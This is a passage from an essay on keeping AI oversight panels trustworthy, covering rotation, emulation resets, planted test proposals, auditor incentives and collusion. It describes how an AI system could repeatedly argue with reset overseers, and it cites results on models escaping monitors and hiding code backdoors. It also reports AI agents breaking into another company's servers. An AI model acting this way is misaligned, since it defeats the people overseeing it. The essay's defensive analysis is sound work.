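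They also assume that the risk of drift stays constant. If it instead starts at zero and rises steadily to 10% a year after 20 years, someone who stays throughout still has a 63% chance of drifting, but short terms avoid the riskiest years. Or perhaps 27% of overseers drift in their first two years and those who get through that period are fairly safe, with the same 63% total over 20 years. In that case, replacing an overseer who has got through the first two years increases the risk of drift.

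| Risk of drift during time in office | Lone overseer, new every two years | Panel of three, new every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 5% a year | 63% | 23% |
| Starts at zero and rises | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Starts high and falls | 96% | 86% |

Nobody has data on how the risk of drift would change over an amplified overseer's term. Isolation and habit would make the risk grow with time, but a sudden increase in power might do most of its damage early. Bendahan and colleagues' experiment hints at early change, but it was short. This timing matters more here than whether there is one overseer or a panel, so a company would be unwise to fix the length of terms before it has some evidence.

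The other weak assumption is that every newcomer is sound. Each replacement is another chance to appoint the wrong person. If 3% of appointees are unsound when they start, and drift is constant at 5% a year, a panel with two-year terms has a 34% chance of failing within 20 years. One-year terms lower that to 29%, but three-month terms bring it back to 34%, because the company makes 240 appointments, compared with 30 under two-year terms.

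### Resetting an emulated overseer

With emulations, a company could avoid making new appointments. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how. An operator saves an emulation's state and makes many copies of it. The operator puts some copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspects their software directly. If they prove trustworthy, the operator runs other copies of the same state for a short time, deletes them before their values can change much, and starts fresh ones.

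Test results for one state apply to every copy made from it, at least when the copies first start. Employers of ordinary people can't reuse results this way, because testing one candidate reveals little about the next. But the schedule would be demanding, since a two-year term for an emulation running at a thousand times human speed ends after about 17.5 hours of real time.

Shulman was writing about economic and political competition, not oversight panels. He expected "superorganisms", groups of emulations that willingly accept deletion for a shared aim, to out-compete emulations that want to survive. For example, an employer could save an emulated worker when it is most alert and use a fresh copy for every short task.

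The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that copies working on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that has learned it all. If every copy comes from one central version, that version may be decent at most tasks but much worse at each than a specialist, and innovation would suffer.

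Hanson also doubted that values can be separated from everything else a mind learns. He thought Shulman seemed to picture values as something like a small file that can be copied with almost no effort. If values are mixed up with skills and habits, a mind's values may change as it adapts to new circumstances, and finding and removing the resulting differences could be "quite expensive". Hanson added that shared values do not guarantee good coordination, and that contracts and property rights already achieve most of what Shulman wanted from superorganisms.

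Some of this matters less for oversight. A panel doesn't need to be innovative to apply the same standards this year as last year, and contracts are a weak defence against an overseer who sincerely believes a dangerous plan is good. Hanson's point about lost learning is more serious. If the operator resets the overseers after every meeting, they can't remember that the AI system made a similar request last month or that its previous assurances turned out to be false. The AI system can remember, so it could try one argument after another on what is effectively the same person, learn which ones work, and never face an overseer who has become suspicious. This would add to the advantage Wei Dai thought manipulators already have.

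*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay about whether advanced AI could keep institutions stable for millions of years, acknowledges that systems can't work competently if they are constantly reset, and suggests dividing the roles. Some systems would stay in service long enough to understand their tasks, while fresher systems supervise them. The fresher systems might not be able to judge every decision, but they could prevent catastrophic ones. For a decision with very high stakes, an institution could start several copies from the original state and give each the arguments in a different order. If their verdicts depend on the order, something other than the merits of the case is influencing them.

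This could also work for a human panel. The company could let experienced overseers handle ordinary requests and require approval from a fresh panel for anything irreversible. But someone would have to explain the case to the fresh panel, and the explanation could mislead it.

#### What resetting can't fix

Resetting an overseer also restores any flaws in the saved state. If there is a 5% chance that testing missed a serious flaw in that state, a panel made up entirely of its copies has at least a 5% chance of failing, however many members it has and however often the operator resets them. Staged tests only cover situations the testers thought of, which may not include the unfamiliar ones that worried Dai. As with other shared mistakes, using emulations of different people would help.

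A reset also undoes learning along with drift. *AGI and Lock-in* lists reasons why human goals change, including hunger, ageing, social pressure, new information and new arguments. Most people would be glad to undo changes caused by hunger or pressure. But Christopher Hitchens defended waterboarding until he underwent it himself, and resetting him afterwards would have restored his earlier view.

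*AGI and Lock-in* describes a partial solution in which a copy of the overseer from before an experience reads a short, accurate summary of the later overseer's reasons. If the copy is confident that the later overseer has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken, that is a sign of drift. This check closely fits the definition of value drift, which refers to the earlier version's judgement. But the copy may also reject real moral progress, because some insights are hard to accept without the experience that led to them. An institution that feared drift enough could even forbid its overseers to consider troubling ideas, which would keep their values stable but also prevent them from improving.

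The saved state also becomes outdated. An overseer saved today would have to catch up on twenty years of events before judging a plan in 2046. The more there is to learn, the longer the copy has to run and the more its values may change before it makes its first decision.

#### Is it wrong to delete an overseer?

Shulman thought some people would consent to deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, so a person might not mind ending if a very similar copy carries on. On this view, deleting an emulation and starting a copy saved the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer that the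 person dies. Other people might see deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do.

The person in the saved state consents to deletion, but the one who faces it has lived longer and may have changed their mind. If they refuse, an operator who honours the refusal can no longer guarantee resets, while overriding it may be killing someone who wants to live. Choosing only people who don't mind deletion also selects for an unusual attitude to life, which might affect how they judge plans that put other people's lives at risk. The testing is a further problem because it means creating many copies of a person, deceiving them with staged crises and deleting them.

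*AGI and Lock-in* says that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds. People still disagree about personal identity, and an oversight panel is a bad place to settle the question. The company could store retired copies instead of deleting them so it could run them again, but pausing them for a long time without their consent may also be wrong.

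### Refreshing secrets in cryptography

Cryptographers face a similar problem with secrets that must be kept for a long time. In secret sharing, several holders each keep a piece of a secret, such as a company's master key, and anyone with enough of the pieces can reconstruct it. An attacker who steals one piece a year will eventually have enough to reconstruct the secret.

Ostrovsky and Yung, in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991), studied an attacker who moves between machines and may infect every one at some point. The network can still compute reliably if only a limited fraction is infected at any one time, which requires defenders to detect infections as fast as the attacker spreads them. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), turned this idea into a practical method for protecting a secret by splitting it into pieces and renewing them on a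 schedule.

A simplified example shows how the pieces can change while the secret stays the same. Suppose the secret is 7. A dealer picks a line with a height of 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives three holders its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can work out the line and the secret. At the end of the week, the holders add another line with a height of zero at x = 0, such as y = 2x. Their new pieces are 12, 17 and 22, and the secret is still 7. A thief who took the first holder's 10 last week and takes the second holder's 17 this week would calculate the secret as 3.

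In the real method, a single piece reveals nothing useful. To renew the pieces, all the holders contribute random numbers without reconstructing the secret, then erase their old pieces. If a secret has to last five years and the holders renew their pieces every week, an attacker has one week instead of five years to break into enough holders. The method tolerates an attacker who controls fewer than half of the holders in each period.

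Rotation gives a panel a similar defence. Suppose an outsider needs eight months to win over one overseer and can only work on one at a time. On a permanent panel of five, the outsider controls a majority after two years. If new overseers take all five seats every 18 months, the outsider never controls more than two. But an AI system could try to persuade all five at once, in which case rotation helps only if persuasion takes longer than an overseer's term.

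The analogy also fails because the secret exists separately from the people or machines that hold it, and the arithmetic keeps it the same when the pieces change. An overseer's standards of judgement are part of the overseer, so a new appointee brings different ones, and the panel as a whole may not keep the standards it had before.

Even in cryptography, renewal alone doesn't remove an attacker from a machine. Herzberg and colleagues' scheme relies on system managers, who never see the secret, to restart infected machines and install the right programs. A panel similarly depends on whoever resets or appoints its members, and they have far more influence than those system managers.

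### Evidence from bribery experiments

The best experimental evidence on rotation concerns bribery. In 1998, the German government introduced rules to rotate staff in posts at risk of corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999; journal version 2004) tested the idea in a laboratory.

Players took the role of a firm or a public official. In each of 30 rounds, the firm could offer the official a bribe of up to nine "talers", the experiment's currency. An official who accepted received three times the amount offered, but both players then had a 0.3% chance of being disqualified and losing everything they had earned. The official then chose between two decisions. The honest one paid each player 36 talers. The corrupt one paid the firm 56 and the official 30, and took three talers from each of the 16 other participants. The instructions never mentioned bribery.

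In one version, the same firm and official played together throughout. In the other, the computer matched firms with officials at random each round, which represented rotation.

| | Same pairs throughout | New pairs each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with a corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Rotation reduced corrupt decisions by two-thirds. Firms offered less in bribes, and officials who received an offer were less likely to favour the firm in return. Officials refused bribes about as often as before, so some seem to have taken the money and then decided honestly. Without a lasting relationship, firms and officials could not reward each other later.

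Later experiments found similar effects on officials. In Bühren (2020), *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in China and Germany repaid bribes with favours less often when partners changed, and German firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to repaying bribes. Rotation didn't reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions.

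This evidence supports rotation as a defence against bribery. It is weak evidence about drift, because an overseer whose values have changed can make bad decisions without being bribed. Abbink's participants were mostly students, and his comparison group came from an earlier experiment with the same game. He also did not account for the drawbacks of rotation. The biggest problem with applying his result to AI oversight is that his officials never knew which firm they faced. If one AI system makes every request, all the overseers know who is asking, and the system could build a reputation for rewarding approval.

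If different teams and AI systems make requests, the company could copy the experiment without replacing anyone. It could keep a pool of 15 overseers and draw five at random for each request, so no team could count on dealing with the same people again. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* describes a similar practice in customs services, which move officials between offices.

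### Evidence from company auditors

Rotation has a much longer history in accountancy. An outside firm must audit a large company's accounts, and many governments fear that auditors who stay too long will become friendly with the managers they check. American rules require the audit firm to change the partner who leads the work after five years. The European Union requires companies to change the audit firm as well.

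Studies of mandatory auditor rotation have mixed results. Florio (2024) reviewed 128 of them in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* and concluded that it is hard to tell whether rotation improves audits, because the answer depends on the type of rotation, the country's rules and the research method. Researchers also have to infer audit quality from indirect signs, such as how freely a company seems to have adjusted its reported earnings.

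*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz) used data on American companies from 2008 to 2014. On average, it found no evidence that audits get worse the longer a partner stays, and little sign that a new partner notices things the old one missed. This counts against the idea that overseers need replacing every year or two. But partners could stay for at most five years, so the study couldn't show what happens after ten or twenty, which is when a fixed panel in the drift model does badly.

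In *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2021) studied a country that requires rotation of both audit partners and audit firms. They found that changing the partner seemed to improve audits, while changing the firm added no measurable benefit. They caution that new partners may have helped only because the firm would also have to change eventually. If the result carries over, replacing individual overseers may achieve most of what replacing the whole institution would, at a lower cost.

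### Lost expertise and staggered terms

Rotation can also make people work less carefully. Italy limits audit firms to nine years with a client and partners to seven, so some partners start with only a couple of years left. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality among partners with less time left. They suggest these partners had less to gain from learning about the client, received too little of their predecessors' unwritten knowledge, and faced weak monitoring by their successors. An overseer with six months left might also see little point in mastering a difficult new AI system.

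Replacing everyone at once adds to the loss. Gipper and colleagues found that a handover seemed more disruptive when several members of an audit team were new to the client. *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality* (2025) found that audits signed by two partners were consistently better when the partners changed at different times than when both changed together. The difference was concentrated in the first year.

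Staggered terms help in the drift model too. Suppose three overseers serve three-year terms and each has a 5% chance of drifting per year. The panel lacks a sound majority 1.9% of the time on average if all three change together, and 1.3% if one changes each year. Staggering leaves the chance that the panel fails at some point about the same, but a failed panel gets a new member sooner.

However, staggered terms can pass drift on. A newcomer who joins two colleagues with strong, shared views will feel pressure to adopt them, and will later put the same pressure on the next newcomer. Every seat may then be refilled several times without changing the panel's direction. Replacing everyone together prevents this but loses most of the expertise. A company could stagger ordinary terms and occasionally have a completely new panel decide some old cases again.

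Audit firms make handovers less disruptive by "shadowing", in which the next partner follows the work before taking over. A future overseer could likewise spend several months on the panel without a vote. Ideally, the newcomer would also record a private verdict on each request. A large gap between these verdicts and the panel's could mean that the newcomer is inexperienced or that the panel has drifted, and either would be worth investigating.

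### Who gains power when overseers keep changing?

People who stay longer than the overseers gain influence over them. Suppose a new overseer joins the company's panel for a two-year term and inherits a chief of staff who has been there for nine years. The chief of staff knows which past promises the AI system broke, which engineers give straight answers and which requests the panel usually refuses. The overseer will depend on the chief of staff's advice for at least the first year. If the chief of staff has drifted, rotation has moved the drift to someone who has no vote and attracts less attention.

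Permanent AI assistants could have even more influence, since they decide what an overseer sees. Assistants that learn from an overseer's past approvals may also preserve that overseer's drift and pass it to the next one as helpful advice. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends that an institution worried about drift give less power to systems that have acted and learned for a long time and more to those that have changed little. A company that rotates overseers should therefore also replace or reset their assistants. It should change overseers and assistants at different times, because changing both at once would lose most of their memory of earlier work. Unless the company keeps good records, the AI system under oversight will still have a longer memory than either.

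If a panel of emulated overseers blocks a plan, an operator who controls the resets can reset its members, change the briefing and ask again. Suppose a fresh panel wrongly approves a dangerous plan one time in ten, and different briefings make the attempts independent. Seven attempts then give better than even odds of at least one approval, and the members who approve the plan will not know about the earlier refusals. A fixed reset schedule and a permanent public record of every verdict would make this much harder.

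The person who chooses the saved state has more power still. Shulman warned that endless fresh copies of one mind could staff an army and a police force whose loyalty never changes. These copies might enforce a liberal constitution, help check compliance with a treaty in mixed teams with copies from rival states, or maintain a permanent tyranny. Resetting keeps a good overseer from getting worse, but it also prevents drift that could soften a bad one.

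Rotating human overseers gives similar power to whoever appoints them, although that power takes longer to use. If a panel of five has one vacancy a year, anyone who controls appointments for three years will have chosen a majority. Longer terms slow this down but leave more time for drift. The company could have different bodies fill different seats, or choose by lottery from a list of qualified candidates, though the people who draw up the list would still have much of the power.

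## Who checks the overseers, and can a less capable checker do it?

Fixed terms, reset schedules and public records of verdicts protect a panel only if somebody holds the company to them. The company could hire an auditor to study the panel's past decisions and warn the board of any drift, but the auditor could also drift, get lazy or take a bribe. A second auditor could check the first, but someone would then have to check the second, and the company would soon run out of honest and competent people.

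The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, but in Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon thinks it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed both views in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He accepted that an endless chain of guards is impossible but argued that there are several ways to do without one.

### Guardians who watch one another

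One of his solutions is a circle of guards. The first guard watches a treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. In the AI company, the panel could approve plans, an audit office could examine the panel, and a government inspectorate could examine the audit office. The panel would then report inspectors who neglected their work.

If the panel, the audit office and the inspectorate each have an independent 10% chance of drifting, the panel and the audit office both drift 1% of the time. The inspectorate can then notice the problem and have the audit office replaced, and the new auditors can deal with the panel. All three drift only 0.1% of the time. But this assumes that a sound checker always notices drift and can act on it. Replacing the auditors and dealing with the panel also takes time, during which the panel could approve something irreversible.

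Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that guards arranged in a circle can collude, partly because each has indirect power over their own guard. For example, if inspectors expose a lazy audit office, the panel may expose the inspectors in return.

He also studied a straight chain of selfish monitors, in which neighbours can make secret deals. An overseer caught in wrongdoing would pay the auditor up to the full value of the punishment to keep quiet, so the reward for reporting has to be at least that large. But a large reward tempts the auditor to invent accusations, so a second auditor investigates the first and punishes false accusations. If the second auditor detects only half of them, the punishment has to be at least twice the first auditor's reward. The second auditor's reward then has to match that punishment, or the first auditor could buy the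 second's silence.

In this simplified example, the minimum reward doubles at every step. If the first auditor gets $10,000, the tenth must get over $5 million. Strulovici proves that when investigations can fail and rewards have any upper limit, selfish monitors in such a chain will not investigate honestly.

The result is a strong reason to have at least a few people who will report wrongdoing even when they don't benefit from it. Hurwicz called them "intervenors" and thought they existed but were rare. He also argued that selfish people can sometimes end the chain if they have the right incentives. In one of his examples, officials took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation that also helped their own careers. Voters can also end a chain by removing a supervisor who tolerates corruption.

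The chain of auditors should therefore end outside the company, with people who gain from exposing its failures. However, while voters can punish a corrupt mayor when the evidence is easy to understand, they may never learn that a panel approved a dangerous plan, and few could judge the plan if they did.

### Planted proposals

Another answer is to test whether the checker is doing the job. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, a draft of an article published in 2012) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to compare the money in the till with the night's bills and hires Bob to do it. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without looking, and he can do the same if the bonus is for reporting no mismatch. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count the money.

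She solves this by secretly taking some money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which answer will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

Similar tests are common. American airport security staff see images of bombs superimposed on their X-ray screens. Police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers handed them in.

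For the oversight panel, suppose an independent audit office slips invented proposals in among the real ones. It writes them itself, so it knows which are safe and which contain a serious flaw. Four in five are safe. The office pays an overseer $1,250 for approving a safe one and $5,000 for blocking a flawed one, and pays nothing for a wrong answer. An overseer who reads carefully and always answers correctly earns an average of

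0.8 × $1,250 + 0.2 × $5,000 = $2,000

per test. One who approves everything earns 0.8 × $1,250 = $1,000, and one who blocks everything earns 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000. Including safe proposals matters because a test made up only of flawed ones would reward overseers for refusing everything.

Careful reading is worth $1,000 per test to the overseer. But if only one proposal in twenty is a test, the gain averages $50 per proposal, which may not justify the effort of reading several thousand pages. The office can raise the rewards or run more tests.

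Money may matter less to powerful officials than keeping their positions. Suppose the office plants ten flawed proposals a year and reviews the position of any overseer who approves three or more. If sound overseers have a 10% chance of missing each flaw and drifted ones have a 50% chance, the rule flags about 95% of drifted overseers and 7% of sound ones. Because the rule flags some sound overseers, the office should investigate before dismissing anyone.

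A less capable auditor can test an overseer by planting a flaw in a plan and checking whether the overseer finds it. Finding a flaw in a plan of several thousand pages may be far beyond the auditor, but planting one and remembering where it is takes less skill. The auditor only needs to be capable enough to make the planted flaw convincing.

#### What a planted test can miss

An amplified overseer may be able to tell fake plans from real ones. A drifted overseer with that ability will block every flawed test and approve the real plans they want. If they can't recognise tests, they have to behave well all the time, which gives the company most of what it wants from a sound overseer.

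But an overseer who wants a particular disaster needs only one approval. If one in twenty requests to remove the AI system's limits is a fake planted by the audit office, an overseer who approves the first one runs a 5% risk of exposure. Requests this dangerous should be rare, so the office could plant at least as many fakes as there are real requests. Tests on other subjects wouldn't help, because an overseer who has come to believe that the AI system deserves more freedom may still judge everything else well.

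The tests also need protection. Somebody has to stop any fake proposal the overseers approve before the AI system carries it out, and that person must not tell the overseers which proposals are fake. Rahman acknowledges that his scheme fails if the people involved share what they know. The office that runs the tests shouldn't save money when overseers fail them, because that would give it a reason to mark right answers wrong.

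Tests don't have to detect every shortcut. Rahman points out that if no evidence could distinguish a monitor's shortcut from proper monitoring, the shortcut must still detect other people's wrongdoing. He uses this to stop the regress of monitors checking monitors, under assumptions such as a finite number of possible actions. An overseer who skips half of each plan but still catches every kind of flaw equally well hasn't made the panel less safe. But tests that cover only some kinds of flaw can't show that the overseer still catches the other kinds equally well.

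### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on changing auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year study with the state's pollution regulator. Under the existing system, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution.

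The existing system had safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, factories reported paying auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of taking the measurements properly, and some auditors had apparently skipped some of them.

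The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories under a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements received higher pay.

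Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the legal limit. The discrepancy was especially clear for particles in factory smoke, where auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which is evidence that the new system had not simply attracted better people.

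Factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories and falls to 0.11–0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator punished large violations most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of the four changes, because they introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes support one another. For example, a higher fee does little if a factory can still offer an auditor money for a favourable report.

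#### Which parts would work for overseers?

Random assignment and central payment would transfer easily to AI oversight. A government or industry body could collect fees from AI companies, keep a list of qualified auditors and draw one by lottery for each panel. The auditor's pay would have to cover the time it takes to examine difficult decisions properly, since the Gujarat auditors had little reason to do work that cost more than they earned. But there may be few qualified auditors, and some may hope for a job at a company they audit.

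Repeat checks are much harder to apply to an overseer's values than to factory pollution. Two people with the same equipment can measure a factory's smoke ten days apart and compare the results with a legal limit, but values have no agreed unit or instrument. An overseer may also answer differently in a second interview because they remember the first one, are in another mood, or have learned what the auditor wants to hear.

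Paying auditors for accuracy could do harm. If the only way to measure accuracy is to compare two auditors' verdicts, each auditor earns the most by guessing what the other will report. Both might learn to approve every popular overseer, and an auditor who noticed something unusual would lose money by reporting it.

Auditors can still check some facts about overseers, such as whether an overseer opened the evidence, whether an approved plan contained a flaw, and whether the recorded reasons match the verdict. They can also resubmit a request from two years ago with its surface details changed. If an overseer refused the original but approves the new version, the auditors still have to judge whether the change is drift or learning.

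Saved emulations are most like the factories, because a second auditor can repeat a test on a fresh copy that doesn't remember the first test. But the auditors would still have to infer values from the behaviour they measured.

### Enhancing emulations in small steps

An auditor who is much less capable than an overseer may misunderstand the overseer's reasons or fail to notice a lie. In chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a possible way to keep this gap small, which he called "institution design". A project begins with emulations of ordinary ability and enhances them in steps. Less enhanced emulations review the result of each step before the project continues.

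If each enhancement is small enough, no reviewer has to judge a mind far beyond their own. Emulations suit this better than biological people because the project can keep an earlier version and return to it if an enhancement goes badly. The reviewers could also outnumber the newly enhanced emulations, although Christiano warned that numbers may not help much if one member is far cleverer than the rest.

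Small steps can also hide a large change. Suppose each enhancement shifts the emulations' values by one unit on some scale, and reviewers notice only shifts of three units or more. The reviewers approve every new version, but after ten enhancements the emulations' values are ten units from where they began.

A project could ask copies of the original emulations to review every step as well. They would be more likely to notice that the newest version no longer shared their values, but by the tenth step they might not understand it well enough to tell. Reviewers from the previous step would understand the new version better, but their own values may have drifted almost as far. Using both kinds of reviewer would be safer than using either alone, and a disagreement between them would be a good reason to stop and investigate.

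Mistakes can also add up. If each review has a 95% chance of being right and the reviews are independent, ten in a row will all be right about 60% of the time.

### How often does a weaker overseer succeed?

Nobody can test this with enhanced humans, but researchers have tried it with AI models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of different abilities play an overseer, or "Guard", against an opponent trying to defeat oversight, the "Houdini". They measured ability with Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If the Houdini's score in a game is E_H and the Guard's is E_G, the Guard wins with probability

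1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about 9% of the time. But a model's general ability may not match its ability at a particular game, so the researchers estimated separately for each side how much general ability helps.

They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the most advanced Houdini had 400 points more general ability than the first Guard. They allowed intermediate steps, in which each newly checked model oversees the next, and chose the number of steps that worked best.

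| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players find the one secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer finds a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The debate result is less encouraging than it looks because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success rates generally fell further as the gap in ability widened. In Mafia, one deceiver usually beat five weaker opponents who could talk and vote, which suggests that a larger panel may not make up for a large gap.

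The type of task also matters. Extra intelligence helped the overseer more than the opponent in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but it helped the opponent more in Backdoor Code. There, the more intelligent models were more likely to write faults that worked, but they were no better at hiding them.

#### When do more steps help?

The same model gives a way to assess Bostrom's small steps, all of which have to succeed. Suppose the final Houdini has 800 points more general ability than the first Guard, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both sides. Suppose also that checking is easier than deceiving, so an overseer is 400 points ahead in the game when both sides have equal general ability.

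| Number of steps | Chance each step succeeds | Chance all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here, because fewer leave each gap too wide and more add too many chances to fail. If equally intelligent players were also equally good at the game, a single step would be best, but it would succeed only 1% of the time. Small steps therefore help most where checking has an advantage over deception, and a project should look for ways to create that advantage, such as giving reviewers full records or letting them plant tests.

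These results apply to people only by analogy. The experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer systems have overtaken, and the researchers instructed them to deceive or escape. An emulation made from a trusted person might not want to do either. If 10% of enhanced emulations have drifted and reviewers catch 10% of those, review lowers the risk only from 10% to 9%, but both figures are far below the roughly 90% that the Wargames result might suggest. But a real drifted overseer could plan for years and would know the reviewers personally. Engels and colleagues also treat the steps as independent, although a flaw that one reviewer misses may make the next reviewer worse.

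The risk of losing control also accumulates over repeated rounds of oversight. If each yearly round has a 10% chance of ending in permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls below half after about 6.6 years. Even a fairly reliable review may therefore be too weak if the company keeps producing more capable overseers.

### Auditors need people on the inside

Less capable auditors can partly make up for the gap by talking to insiders who know where to look. An engineer might mention that the panel approved a plan after a private meeting, or that the assistants' summaries left out a failed test. But insiders usually depend on the organisation under audit for their jobs.

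A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how difficult it can be to check overseers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. As KJZZ reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine internal records about the break-in. METR published a detailed report in August. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the investigation.

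Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he wrote that the only reason the company gave for firing him was how he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. In their letter, the researchers say he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

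OpenAI gives a different account. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The blogger thezvi, who thinks the firings were a tragedy whatever the reason, reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and remained committed to working with outside evaluators.

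The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company has good reasons to restrict some information, such as security details that would help an attacker, and an employee who serves as liaison to an auditor isn't entitled to share everything. But if staff can't tell what their colleagues did wrong, their safest choice is to tell the auditor as little as possible. This can happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. The three researchers wrote that the company's communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

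A company that wants outsiders to audit its overseers could reduce this problem by agreeing on written rules with the auditor before the work starts. The rules would list what staff may share freely, what needs permission, and who decides unclear cases. Auditors could have the right to interview staff without a manager present. If the company later accused a liaison of breaking the rules, someone outside the company could examine the evidence in confidence before any dismissal took effect.

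Insiders may also need protection from being identified. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies how an official can threaten to punish an informant if an investigation follows. If an auditor investigates every complaint and nothing else, each investigation reveals that someone has complained. If only two assistants knew about a suspicious approval, an overseer could punish both.

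Random inspections make it harder for an overseer to tell whether someone has complained about them. Suppose someone complains about an overseer in 5% of months, and the auditor inspects in 20% of months without a complaint and 40% of months with one. An overseer who is inspected can then infer only a 9.5% chance that somebody complained. But the auditor leaves 60% of complaints uninvestigated that month, which is acceptable for signs of slow drift but not for a warning that the panel is about to approve something irreversible.

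## How can a group of overseers collude or be captured?

Collusion starts inside a panel of overseers, for instance when they approve one another's favourite projects, while capture comes from outside. Unlike shared mistakes, which are accidental, both involve people who want the panel to fail and will adapt to its defences. Random inspections make it safer to report an overseer, but if all the members benefit from the same wrongdoing, none of them may want to report it.

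A remedy for collusion can make capture easier. If overseers never meet in private, they will find it hard to conspire, but also hard to agree to resist a bribe. An outsider may then be able to bribe five of them for less than it would cost to bribe one.

### Does a larger panel cost more to buy?

Bribing a panel of overseers to approve a dangerous plan can cost an outsider almost nothing, as the economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2004). This is true even though the outsider has to win over three people if a panel of five decides by majority, and only one if there is a single overseer.

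Suppose each of the five overseers would lose 100 if the plan passed. A buyer could offer three of them 101 each to approve it, for a total of 303. Buying the approval of a single overseer with the same loss would cost 101.

The buyer can do much better by making the payment depend on how the others vote. An overseer who approves gets 101 if their vote is decisive, meaning the plan would have failed without it, and 1 if it isn't. An overseer who refuses gets nothing. The possible results for Ana, one of the five, are as follows.

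| How many of the other four approve | Ana refuses | Ana approves |
|---|---|---|
| None or one (the plan fails) | 0 | 1 |
| Two (her vote is decisive) | 0 | 101 − 100 = 1 |
| Three or four (the plan passes) | −100 | 1 − 100 = −99 |

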